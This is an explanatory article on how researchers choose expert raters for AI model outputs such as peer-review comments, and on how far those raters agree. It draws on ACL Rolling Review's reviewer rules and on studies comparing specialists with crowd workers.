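# Who Rates Expert Technical Outputs of AI Models, and How Far the Raters Agree

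## What happens when experts rate a model's output?

Expert rating is a way to evaluate language models on work that only a specialist can judge, such as reviews of scientific papers, research ideas or code for reproducing a published result. Researchers ask qualified people to score a model's output on a fixed scale. Usually at least two people score the same output independently, so the researchers can see how much a score depends on who gave it. The method is much older than language models, and many of the statistics for comparing raters' scores come from psychology.

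### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a model can write useful peer-review comments. Peer review is the process in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. The group picks a machine-learning paper on pruning, which means deleting parts of a neural network to make it smaller, and asks the model to list the paper's weaknesses. The model returns three comments:

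- Comment A: "The main results come from one training run each. Repeat them with five random seeds and report the spread, because the gain over the best baseline is only 0.3 points."
- Comment B: "The novelty of the paper is limited."
- Comment C: "It is unclear whether the method would still work on larger networks."

(A random seed is the number that fixes the chance choices in a training run, so a new seed gives a slightly different result.)

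Each review comment is an item, and a rater is a person who scores items. A single score for a whole review would mix good comments with empty ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers first split every human review by hand into single criticisms, using bullet points, paragraph breaks and words like "First" and "Second" as guides. They did this because two reviews can reach the same verdict on a paper while finding quite different problems in it. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, used a program that looked for similar marks. It had split 94 of 100 sampled comments correctly. The six errors matter a little, since a rater who receives only part of a comment can't judge the whole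 of it.

The group now recruits three specialists, and may accept only people who could review for the conference in question. Each gets the paper, the three comments and written instructions. They work alone because a rater who saw another's scores might match them out of politeness. Careful researchers also hide each item's source from the raters. For *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), two graduate students with reviewing experience judged model-written passages against human-written ones without being told which were which.

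The raters score every comment on four categories. A category is one quality that raters score separately from the others. Sadallah and colleagues chose these four for RevUtil, their collection of 1,430 rated review comments:

- Actionability: how far the comment tells the authors what to do.
- Grounding and specificity: how clearly it points to a part of the paper and names what is wrong there.
- Verifiability: how well the reviewer supports the claims in the comment.
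- Helpfulness: how useful the comment is to the authors overall, which is openly a matter of the rater's own judgement.

Human reviewers wrote the comments in RevUtil, but its scale can be used on a model's comments with little change. *ProReviewer* (2026) applies a similar scale to model-written reviews, replacing helpfulness with technical depth.

Every category has five levels. A level is one step on a category's scale, here from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). On actionability, for example, level 1 means that the authors would not know what to do after reading the comment, and level 5 means that the comment names an action and explains how to carry it out. The three raters send back these scores, which are invented:

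| Item | Rater | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Comment A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Comment A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Comment B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Comment B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Comment C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Comment C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

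Before using the scores, the group compares them. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which raters who work independently give the same items the same or similar ratings ("annotator" is another word for rater). The crudest way to measure it is to count how often each pair of raters chose the same level. Three raters make three pairs, so three comments give nine comparisons per category. On actionability six of the nine match, and on helpfulness only four do. Researchers seldom stop at this count, because some matches happen by chance and 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Some formulas account for both.

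Most of the disagreement in the table comes from Comment C. Rater 2 presumably read it as a request to run an experiment on a larger network, which any author would know how to do, while Rater 1 read it as a vague doubt. Comments like this are common in real data. In RevUtil, three people rated each of the 1,430 comments, and all three chose different levels of actionability for 222 comments and different levels of helpfulness for 319.

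Finally, the group combines the scores, most simply by averaging them. The average helpfulness is 5 for Comment A, 1.3 for Comment B and 3 for Comment C, which gives the model an average of 3.1 across the three comments. The raters disagreed about Comment C, but its average would also be 3 if they had all called it middling, so the group may prefer to keep the separate scores as well.

Three comments on one paper are too few to support much of a conclusion. Real studies are far larger and take much more of the raters' time. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 2,960 items. Only 27 of the 82 papers had a second rater, so the study can measure agreement only on the 908 items that two people rated. Its scale was simpler than the one in the example. Raters first marked each criticism as correct or incorrect. If it was correct, they rated its significance on a three-level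 scale, and if it had at least some significance, they marked the evidence for it as sufficient or insufficient.

The word "category" can confuse anyone who goes on to read about the statistics. In the example, a category is a quality, such as helpfulness, which other researchers call an aspect, a dimension or a criterion. In most statistics texts, a category is one of the labels a rater can choose for an item, in other words a level. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures for language data, write of items "labeled with categories", and James (2026) uses the word in the same way in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among such measures. Even Sadallah and colleagues call their levels "label categories" in an appendix. When James gives a formula in which *k* is the number of possible categories, the right value for the example is therefore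 5, the number of levels. Using 4, the number of qualities, would give a plausible but wrong answer.

### Agreeing and being right

All three raters gave Comment A a 5 for helpfulness. Suppose the research group sent them only the main text of the paper, and the appendix reports every result with five random seeds. Comment A then asks the authors to do something they have already done, so it is of almost no use to them, and all three raters are wrong even though they agree completely.

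Reliability is how far a repeated measurement would give the same result, and validity is how far a rating measures the quality that the researchers want to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, describe these as whether a measurement can be repeated and whether it is correct. Comment A's rating has high reliability, since three other specialists with the same pages would very probably give it a 5 too. But its validity is poor, and adding more raters would not improve it.

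Kim and colleagues sorted 260 remarks on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, and 37 were about criticisms that a paper lacked something it contained. In one case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models. The scientist rating the comment pointed to the lines that describe the correction. A rater who had seen only the comment might well have scored it highly, because it is detailed and cites a real problem. For RevUtil, Sadallah and colleagues had raters judge each comment without the paper, so a high helpfulness score there can only mean that a comment looks helpful to someone who has not checked it. That may be good enough for advising reviewers on how to write, but it is weaker than what "helpfulness" normally means.

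Inter-annotator agreement is evidence about only one kind of reliability. Another kind, test-retest reliability, is whether the same rater gives the same score on a later day. Researchers hardly ever measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported it. Researchers measure agreement between raters much more often, partly so that outsiders will accept their data. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects, and several acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correct ratings but felt they had to reach it anyway for that reason.

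Agreement is still desirable because if the three raters' scores were no more alike than chance would produce, the raters could not all be measuring the same quality, and an average of their scores would be hard to interpret. But showing validity requires evidence from outside the scores. James recommends publishing examples of ambiguous cases or comparing the ratings with an external reference. For Comment A, searching the appendix would be enough.

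### Why people still do the rating

Some model output can be checked without raters. A test suite runs a piece of code and compares its results with the expected ones, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formally written proof. No such check exists for whether a review comment is worth an author's time. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) notes that researchers have long treated tasks outside mathematics and programming as "non-verifiable", because it is hard to write scoring rules for them that are both complete and accurate. The case for using human raters is that these tasks lack an automatic check, even though the same paper calls human judgement on open-ended tasks "naturally inconsistent".

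Rating a criticism sometimes requires knowing what a field considers normal. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing the fitted parameters and simulation details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the paper left them out but called the criticism irrelevant for this paper, because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. A program could have confirmed that the parameters were absent, but it could not have determined that nobody in the field minds.

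Even in mathematics, an automatic check may cover only part of what matters. *VeriMath* (2026) describes a system that writes exam questions and checks them automatically. The automatic check accepted 94.0% of the questions, while mathematics educators, who did not know which model had written each question, passed about 56%. To pass, a question had to be correct, match the curriculum, and score at least 4 out of 5 for both clarity and fit with the intended difficulty. Most questions met the first two conditions, and the last two brought the pass rate down. The educators' figure comes from only 83 completed reviews, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a 38-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

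Experts are slow and expensive, however, and a group that tests a new model every month cannot ask them for another 469 hours each time. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that rates outputs in place of a person. The researcher puts the level definitions and the item to be rated in the model's instructions, and the model returns a score. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) prints such instructions, with a five-level actionability scale very similar to the one in RevUtil. For *ProReviewer*, three different LLM judges score each review, and people also rate reviews.

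Researchers then also use the human ratings to check the judge. In *PaperCritic* (2026), a small example, three experts and a language model rated the same 226 points from reviews of seven conference submissions. Agreement was 0.624 between the model and the experts and 0.597 among the experts, so the model matched the experts about as well as they matched each other. The first figure is hard to interpret without the second, which the researchers could calculate only because several experts rated the same points.

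This kind of check treats any mistake the raters share as correct. If all three specialists give Comment A a 5 because they never saw the appendix, a judge that has read the appendix and gives it a 1 will appear less accurate than a judge that also gives it a 5.

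## Why limit raters to people who could review for the venue?

Any mistake the raters share ends up in the results, so the choice of raters matters a good deal. Some research groups borrow a rule from peer review and use only eligible reviewers, meaning people who meet a venue's published conditions for reviewing its submissions. A venue is a conference or journal that selects papers by peer review.

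The usual reasons are that eligible reviewers can spot technical errors, know what their community expects of a paper, have credentials outsiders can check, and give ratings close to those of real peer review. Each reason is partly right, but how far it holds depends on what venues require of reviewers, which is less than the word "eligible" suggests.

### What the rules require

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language technology, runs ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service shared by its conferences. At least three reviewers assess each submitted paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, summarizes their reviews. The authors can then submit the paper and its reviews to one of the conferences.

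Under ACL Rolling Review (ARR)'s *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), reviewers needed at least two papers in the main ACL venues or in Findings, a series for papers that the conferences publish outside the main program. They also needed at least one more paper in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, or at a major machine learning or AI venue. ARR published both lists of venues.

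A researcher with two papers at EMNLP, one of the main ACL conferences, and one at the machine-learning conference ICML could therefore review, but someone with ten ICML papers and none in an ACL venue could not. The announcement did not restrict author position, so someone who had been fifth author three times would pass. Reviewers also did not need a doctorate or reviewing experience. ARR required more of area chairs, who needed a doctorate or a main-conference paper more than five years old, four papers in the main ACL venues or Findings, two further papers, and extensive reviewing experience.

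NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was less strict about its criteria for reviewers. When it invited people to nominate themselves as reviewers for 2025, it acknowledged that many strong reviewers might not meet the criteria and gave them a text box to make their case. It also warned that it might invite only a random subset of the eligible candidates, and asked the others not to conclude that they were unqualified. So "could review for NeurIPS" and "has reviewed for NeurIPS" describe different groups, and readers should not treat a study that uses one phrase as if it had used the other.

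### Spotting technical errors

Someone who has published on neural networks has probably trained a few, and knows how much results vary between random seeds. Raters need that knowledge to judge comment A in the example, because the comment matters only if a gain of 0.3 points could be due to the choice of seed. A rater who has never run such an experiment can see that the comment is specific, but can't tell whether the concern is reasonable.

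A count of papers is a rough guide to this kind of knowledge. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) sorts submissions into 30 regular subject areas, from speech recognition to phonology to efficient methods, and a person can qualify on papers from any of them. A rater with one paper on pruning would probably judge Comment A better than a rater with ten papers on parsing sentences, but only the parsing specialist meets the rule. ARR's organizers were aware of the problem. In July 2025 they introduced exemptions, under which they would consider excusing authors who technically qualified but felt that they lacked the expertise. They withdrew the exemptions in October 2026.

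Venues match reviewers to papers by topic in a separate step. According to ACL Rolling Review (ARR)'s *Peer review process participants*, software picks three reviewers for each paper, and the area chair then checks and adjusts the picks because they may fit badly. The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* describe an interface that lets the area chair sort candidates by research area, seniority and affinity score, which measures how closely a reviewer's work resembles the submission. Under the *ARR Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers should also check whether they can handle their assigned papers before they start writing.

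Matching raters to papers is more useful than requiring them to meet the venue's threshold for reviewers. A research group with a handful of papers can do the matching by asking each rater which ones they would have agreed to review. Experiments would have to test whether eligible people then rate better than others.

### Knowing a community's standards

ACL Rolling Review said it requires earlier papers from its field because "each scientific community has its norms and expectations", a reason that is not mainly about competence. If the pool of reviewers is too diverse, they may judge a paper by another community's standards, which frustrates its authors.

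Some of these norms are concrete rules that change what counts as a good comment. Under the rules of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), authors do not have to provide a detailed comparison with work that appeared less than three months before the deadline if it would take additional experiments. A model's criticism of a paper for leaving out such a comparison may look well informed to an outsider, but an eligible reviewer should see that it breaks the rules. Comment A is affected by another norm: ARR does not require reviewers to read appendices, and it expects authors to put anything necessary for assessing their claims in the main text. If the five-seed results are only in the appendix, the authors are partly at fault. Following Comment A would still mean repeating work they have done, but a rater who knows the rule might give it a 2 or a 3 for helpfulness where another would give it a 1.

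ACL Rolling Review (ARR) also lists 17 common reviewing shortcuts, including dismissing results as not novel and saying that the authors could also have done some extra experiment. Comment B is clearly an example of the first. Comment C comes close to the second, but its doubt is fair if the paper makes a claim about large networks. A rater from another field might well find Comment C sensible.

But the list exists because eligible reviewers keep taking these shortcuts. Since March 2026, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has offered its reviewers an optional tool, REVAS, which comments on draft reviews without suggesting content. The first version used the same four categories as the example and flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. ARR cautions that a flagged review is not necessarily at fault, so not all 209 comments are necessarily bad. Still, if reviewers need reminding of their community's standards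 when they write comments, they probably need reminding when they rate them too. Raters therefore need the relevant norms in their instructions, whatever they have published.

A more awkward problem with this reason is that people who share norms tend to give similar scores even where the norms are mistaken. Suppose everyone in a field regards five seeds as enough, but this kind of experiment needs twenty. A panel of eligible reviewers would agree closely on Comment A and be wrong, and an outside statistician who rated it correctly would lower the agreement. Choosing raters for their shared standards can therefore raise reliability without improving validity, which is a weakness if the researchers want to know whether a comment is true rather than how the venue's reviewers would receive it.

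When a paper falls between two fields, the researchers first have to decide which field's standards apply. They can use ACL Rolling Review's rule of thumb for authors, which is that a paper is connected to a community if a substantial proportion of its references come from that community. If the pruning paper mostly cites work from ICML and NeurIPS, ACL reviewers are the wrong raters for it, however many papers they have published.

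### A credential that others can check

"At least two papers in the main ACL venues" is a more precise requirement than "expert", which can mean a professor or a second-year doctoral student. Anyone with the rater's name can check whether the rater meets it in the ACL Anthology or in DBLP, a public index of computer-science papers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) uses such records to build its own pool of reviewers and, according to its *ARR Changelog*, added in October 2026 a program that checks qualifications.

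The records contain errors, mostly because people share names. ACL Rolling Review has instructions for authors whose DBLP or Anthology page includes other people's papers, and says that corrections take time. It now requires every author, even one who has never published, to have an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers. This helps tell people apart and prevent fraud. A rating study with a dozen raters can simply ask each of them to confirm their list of papers.

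A harder problem to fix is that the records show who has written papers, while a study needs people who are skilled at judging them. A public history of each person's reviewing would be better evidence of that skill, but according to the changelog, OpenReview, the platform ARR runs on, is still developing one. For now, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) lets people with too few publications but an excellent record of reviewing for ARR apply for manual verification.

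The credential is also harder for most readers of a study to check than it sounds, because researchers usually keep their raters anonymous. Readers have to trust that someone counted the raters' papers. But they at least know what was counted, which they wouldn't if the study only called its raters "experts".

### Likeness to real peer review

If a research group wants to claim that a model's reviews would be acceptable at an ACL conference, its raters should be the kind of people who review there. This is a good reason to limit raters when the claim is about the venue, but not when the claim is that the reviews are correct.

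Even for claims about the venue, the rating process only partly resembles peer review there. ARR reviewers can revise their reviews after seeing the authors' response, and they can discuss the paper before the area chair weighs everything. ARR also tries to give each paper at least one senior reviewer and to avoid choosing two from the same research group. Three raters who work alone have none of this. The researchers can't simply copy the venue's procedure, because the raters must work alone for their agreement to be measurable.

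Real reviewers don't always meet the rule either. When ACL Rolling Review (ARR) relaxed its threshold in May 2025, it continued to let reviewers pass work to less experienced colleagues and mentor them through it. Study raters also choose to take part, whereas from May 2025 ARR could assign reviews to any qualified author of a submission. A study with willing raters and a modest number of items may therefore measure more careful judgement than a submission normally gets.

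The raters in the example also have a different role from reviewers, since they assess reviews rather than papers. At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), that is part of the area chair's job, and ARR expects area chairs to press the writers of poor reviews to improve them. When ARR wanted help validating and annotating the results from REVAS, it asked for volunteers at the level of area chair and above. A group that wants its ratings of review comments to resemble real practice should probably use the area chairs' conditions, which few people meet. The reviewers' conditions are the right ones for rating a model-written paper.

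### Eligibility depends on the date

ARR has changed its threshold for reviewers three times in little more than a year:

| Period | Condition for reviewers | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Three papers in main ACL venues or Findings | |
| From May 2025 | Two such papers, plus one in the ACL Anthology or at a major machine-learning or AI venue | Feedback that three was too strict |
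| May 2026 cycle | A lower threshold, with no figure in ARR's announcement | Too few reviewers for the submissions |
| From August 2026 | Broader criteria | To keep reviewing open to more people as ARR prepared to limit submissions |

The change in May 2026 was a response to a shortage of reviewers, not a new view of who can judge a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose 62% between January and May, from 10,518 to 17,087, while reviewers rose 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. With three reviews for each paper, the average load would have gone from about 3.7 reviews per person to 4.8. Keeping it at the January level would have taken about 14,000 reviewers, some 3,400 more than ARR had.

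ARR lowered the threshold for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions. It had also considered giving every qualified author the same load. It conceded that its decision "may negatively affect the quality of the review process". The letter came out on June 20, after the submissions were in, so some people became eligible to review partway through the cycle.

Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has reviewed only as many submissions as its reviewers can handle. It guarantees a review only if a submission comes with a qualified person who agrees to serve, and each person can do this for at most two submissions. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. Eligibility therefore helps decide whose papers get reviewed, which gives ARR a reason to widen the criteria out of fairness to authors. It has lengthened its list of qualifying venues and takes requests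 for more. ARR keeps the current criteria on a separate page.

A doctoral student with one ACL paper, one EMNLP paper and one paper at the AI conference AAAI was not eligible to review for ARR in April 2025 but was eligible a month later, because the rule had changed. Two studies that both used "raters eligible to review for ACL" may therefore have recruited rather different people if one ran in early 2025 and the other in late 2026. A study should state the rule it applied and the date. Better still, it should report how many papers its raters had published, how many reviews they had written and in which subjects, since those figures don't depend on the venue's rule.

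### How studies set the bar

Researchers who evaluate models rarely need a venue's exact rule for reviewers, and many write their own. *LMR-BENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce code from research on language models, required raters to meet at least two of three conditions. *IdeaAnchor*, on research ideas, required a first-author paper. In *LLM-REVal*, a study of language models as reviewers, seven of the thirteen raters had reviewed papers before.

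A two-of-three rule admits people by different routes, much as NeurIPS does with its text box, and makes it easier for people with unusual careers to qualify. But two qualifying raters may have only one qualification in common. Requiring one first-author paper is less demanding than ARR's requirement of three papers, but it better shows that the person did the work, since a first author has normally done most of it and a fifth author may have done very little. Reviewing experience is the most direct evidence of the three because it concerns the task itself.

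*LLM-REVal* uses a mixed panel of thirteen people, seven of whom have reviewed. If a study draws two raters at random from such a panel, both will be experienced reviewers only 27% of the time, and neither will be 19% of the time. An average over the panel combines the ratings of reviewers and non-reviewers. The results can describe reviewers if the researchers report the two groups separately, but with six or seven people in each group, the comparison will be rough.

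It also matters what the qualified people did. In *LMR-BENCH* they prepared the tasks, while automatic tests and an LLM judge scored the models' code. Their qualifications are a reason to trust that the tasks are sensible and the reference solutions correct, but no human expert's rating contributed to the models' scores. The raters in *LLM-REVal* judged papers, so their experience bears directly on the results. When a paper lists strict conditions for its annotators, readers may want to see whether those people wrote the questions, checked the answers or rated the models' outputs.

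### What a narrow pool costs

Eligible reviewers are scarce. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) had 10,636 reviewers in May 2026, or about 350 per subject area if they were spread evenly, which they surely are not. A research group has to exclude those who work with the authors, have already seen the paper or have no time. Few have much time, because ARR can ask a person who serves on behalf of two submissions to write up to ten reviews in a cycle. In June 2026, ARR told overloaded authors that it could not reduce anyone's load because it would find no volunteers to take over the work.

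Requiring raters who could review for the venue makes a study more expensive. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues took about nine and a half minutes per item. At that pace, three ratings for each of 1,000 review comments would take roughly 475 hours. Under a fixed budget, stricter requirements for raters mean fewer items or fewer raters per item. A study with two very well qualified raters and 50 items may be less informative than one with five moderately qualified raters and 300 items, particularly if the goal is to measure how much raters differ.

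A publication rule also selects people with similar backgrounds. In its May 2025 lists, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) counted venues in language technology, machine learning, computer vision and AI. The lists included no medical or general linguistics journals, although ARR has subject areas for clinical applications and linguistic theories. A hospital doctor with thirty papers on diagnosis in medical journals would not have qualified to review a paper on a diagnostic chatbot, but might be the only person available who could see that the chatbot's advice was dangerous. ARR did consider exceptions when a paper had no qualified reviewers, and a study that uses its rule should do the same.

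Requiring raters to be eligible reviewers does not prevent conflicts of interest. The people who build a system for writing reviews are often eligible themselves, as are their colleagues, and they are inexpensive and easy to recruit. But they want the system to do well. Hiding the source of each item only partly protects against this bias, because someone who has read hundreds of a model's comments will often recognize its style. Venues treat conflicts of interest separately from eligibility, and a study should do the same by excluding its own authors from the rating, or at least by reporting their scores separately.

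The last drawback is that a rule based on publications bars everyone who hasn't published from rating. According to ACL Rolling Review, 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Newcomers like these might gain the most from a model that gives them comments before they submit. Excluding them could distort the scores, because experts can only guess what a newcomer would make of a comment. An experienced reviewer may give Comment A a 5 for actionability because the fix is obvious to them, while a first-time author might not know how to report a spread over five seeds or why it matters.

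### When other raters are the right ones

The choice of raters should depend on who will use the output and what the researchers want to claim about it. If the claim is that a venue's reviewers would accept something, eligible reviewers are the obvious raters. If the claim is that a criticism is technically correct, the raters should be specialists in that exact topic, wherever they have published. Mathematics educators were a sensible choice for the exam questions in *VeriMath* because they know what a curriculum requires and what students find hard, while a widely published number theorist may know neither. The best judge of reproduced code is someone who would have to run and maintain it, possibly an engineer who has never written a paper.

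There is a strong case for asking the reviewed paper's authors to rate helpfulness. They know what is in their appendix, so they would not have been fooled by Comment A. ARR already lets authors report problems with a review under twelve headings after the discussion period, and the area chair records whether the complaint was taken into account or seemed unreasonable. The area chair's check is needed because authors have a stake in the outcome and may not find a correct comment helpful if it gets their paper rejected. ARR also has to remind authors not to present scientific disagreements as misconduct by the reviewer.

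A study can also divide the rating categories between specialists and authors. Specialists could rate verifiability and grounding, which require knowledge of the subject, and authors could rate actionability and helpfulness, which concern the effect on them. The drawback is that this requires two panels. Researchers should calculate agreement within each panel, because a gap between specialists and authors may reflect their different positions more than carelessness.

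The choice of raters also depends on the level of the venue. People who do not meet ARR's conditions may still review for workshops, which are smaller and often more specialized, if the organizers accept them. These reviewers are the right people to judge a tool that helps students with their first workshop paper. A panel that met the full ARR rule might hold the tool's comments to a stricter standard than intended.

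## Do eligible reviewers rate better than other people?

Specialists usually rate better than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, but there is little evidence that a publication record explains the difference. None of the studies below compares people who just meet a venue's threshold with people who just miss it. The older ones compare specialists with crowd workers.

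### Crowd workers and specialists

Crowd workers are popular because they are fast. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) mentions a team that collected 7,000 ratings from them in one day. *SummEval* (2020) tested whether crowd workers' ratings match those of experts. Five crowd workers and three experts rated the same summaries, which 16 models had generated from 100 news articles, in four categories on a five-point scale. The crowd workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks on the crowdsourcing website and an approval rate of 97%. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization. The third had written a senior thesis on it and would probably not have qualified to review for ARR.

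The researchers averaged the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores for each summary and found almost no correlation between the two. The crowd workers' scores were spread in much the same way on all four categories, perhaps because their overall impression of a summary influenced how they rated each one. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the experts gave most models an average above 4.6 for factual consistency, which left little difference to detect. But their averages for coherence ranged from 2.3 to 4.2, so this can't be the whole explanation.

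The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with each other slightly more than the experts initially did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts. Judged by that measure alone, a study with only crowd workers would have seemed more reliable.

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) surveyed 45 papers and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowd tasks. They also had English teachers and crowd workers rate stories and poems. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, telling human writing from a model's required experts like these teachers. However, Karpinska and colleagues found that crowd workers rated better when they saw a human-written text next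 to the model's. The crowd workers had partly lacked a sense of what good work looks like, and an example can supply some of that.

Translation offers the clearest test of whether the choice of raters changes a ranking. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took translations from WMT 2020, a yearly competition for translation systems, and had new people rate them. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by humans. Crowd workers and six professional translators used the same seven-level scale. Six other professionals marked every error and its severity instead. The human translations ranked as follows:

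| Human translation | Original competition | Crowd, seven levels | Professionals, seven levels | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. In the original competition, crowd workers had ranked human translation B, from Chinese to English, last of the nine they rated. That wasn't an entirely fair test of the crowd workers, because they had compared each translation with another English version rather than with the Chinese source.

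Crowd workers and professionals both used the seven-level scale, so they are easier to compare. The correlation between their rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.94 for English–German but only 0.33 for Chinese–English (1 would mean the same order). Some of the Chinese–English disagreement may be noise, since each sentence had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

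A pool of raters that sounds well qualified can still get things wrong if the ratings are sparse or the procedure is poor. Translation P is an example. Linguists produced it by rephrasing an existing translation as much as possible, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers rate such texts lower because they prefer literal translations. But the raters who ranked it last in the original competition were researchers and translators.

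All these comparisons assume that the specialists are correct, which a sceptic would question. *LongEval* (2023) avoids the problem by using summaries in which the researchers had planted errors. Crowd workers with the website's own "Master's" qualification judged 62% of cases correctly, not much better than guessing between two answers. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right. The freelancers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa (a figure similar to alpha) of 0.71, compared with 0.15 for the crowd workers. They were not researchers, so a relevant skill was enough for this task.

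The gap probably matters more as models improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that favored crowd workers used older, weaker translation systems, so their findings may not carry over to better ones. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that crowd workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. This is a serious weakness for rating a model's review comments, which are nearly always fluent. The survey also reports that crowd workers find usefulness very hard to judge but can assess some other qualities.

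### Standing in the field and knowledge of the topic

Crowd workers and specialists differ in training, pay and motivation as well as in knowledge, so comparing them can't show which kind of knowledge matters. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this because its raters were more similar. The study recruited 15 graduate students in AI to judge points from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The students used a five-level scale to rate whether each criticism was factually correct and whether the paper already answered each reviewer's questions.

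The researchers divided the students into five groups of three by research interest. Each group chose eight papers that were relevant to all its members, and all three members rated every point in the reviews of those papers, 573 points across the five groups. Each student also had a relevance score for each paper:

- 5: works on the exact subtopic and can judge fine points of the claims, methods and data.
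- 4: works on a neighboring subtopic and regularly uses the paper's methods or works in its domain.
- 3: works in the same broad area but on another subtopic, and may miss subtleties.
- 2: has only a loose connection to the paper, such as general experience of machine learning.
- 1: works outside the field and would need a lot of background reading.

Relevance and publications are different things. One student had 13 publications and an average relevance of 4.25, while another had none and an average of 4.00. The groups compare like this:

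| Group's topic | Average publications | Average relevance | Relevance of least relevant member | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 5.33 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.663 |
| Model reasoning and compression | 1.33 | 3.96 | 3.88 | 0.580 |
| Language and vision models | 6.67 | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.489 |
| Image generation | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.357 |
| Prompting | 3.33 | 3.92 | 3.13 | 0.254 |

The median alpha was 0.489, which Ryu and colleagues call moderate. They calculated it after the students had rechecked each point whose highest and lowest scores were at least two levels apart. The students did this without seeing each other's scores, and corrected clear mistakes. Agreement was presumably lower before the recheck.

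Agreement within a group did not rise with its number of publications. The group with the fewest publications ranked second in agreement, and the group with the most ranked third. The researchers went through the disagreements by hand and found that most came from students with low relevance to the papers. They identified two such students, one in the image-generation group with an average relevance of 3.50 and one in the prompting group with 3.13. These students had two and three publications respectively, more than some students in groups that agreed well. The table fits this explanation, since ranking the groups by their least relevant member gives the same order as ranking them by agreement, apart from one tie.

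But the explanation is based on two people, either of whom might have been careless or unusually strict for reasons unrelated to relevance. The groups also rated different papers, and reviews of prompting papers may be harder to judge than reviews of time series papers. No student had a relevance below 3 for any paper, so we can't tell from the study how an outsider would have done. The disagreements don't prove that the two students were wrong, although they probably were when the other two raters knew the topic better.

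Even so, it's the best evidence here on how a research group should choose raters, and it supports matching them to papers over counting their publications.

### Testing raters instead of checking credentials

Researchers can also find out directly whether people are able to do the job. There are four common methods, and many studies combine them:

- **Qualification test.** Candidates read the instructions and answer questions that resemble the real task. For *UniSumEval* (2024), crowd workers answered ten such questions, and the researchers accepted only those who got all ten right.
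- **Trial items with known answers.** Raters score a few items whose correct scores the researchers already know. In the pruning example, the group could plant a comment asking for an experiment that the paper already reports. Anyone who calls it helpful has not checked the paper.
- **Attention checks.** The researchers hide something in the work that only a person who isn't reading would get wrong. This catches carelessness but says nothing about skill.
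- **Self-rated expertise.** Before scoring an item, raters state how well they know its topic, on a scale like the one in *ReviewScore*. People can misjudge themselves, and those who earn money per item have a reason to exaggerate.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 crowd workers who all had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. In the qualification test, the workers studied examples, explained the task in their own words and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions. The last summary came with an instruction to ignore the task and pick certain answers, which 62 workers missed. Only 26 passed the whole test, with at most one mistake.

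Those 26 then took an endurance test of rating 40 more summaries, and 12 finished it. Eight completed the main task, which was to compare 120 summaries with reference versions. Finding the 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each.

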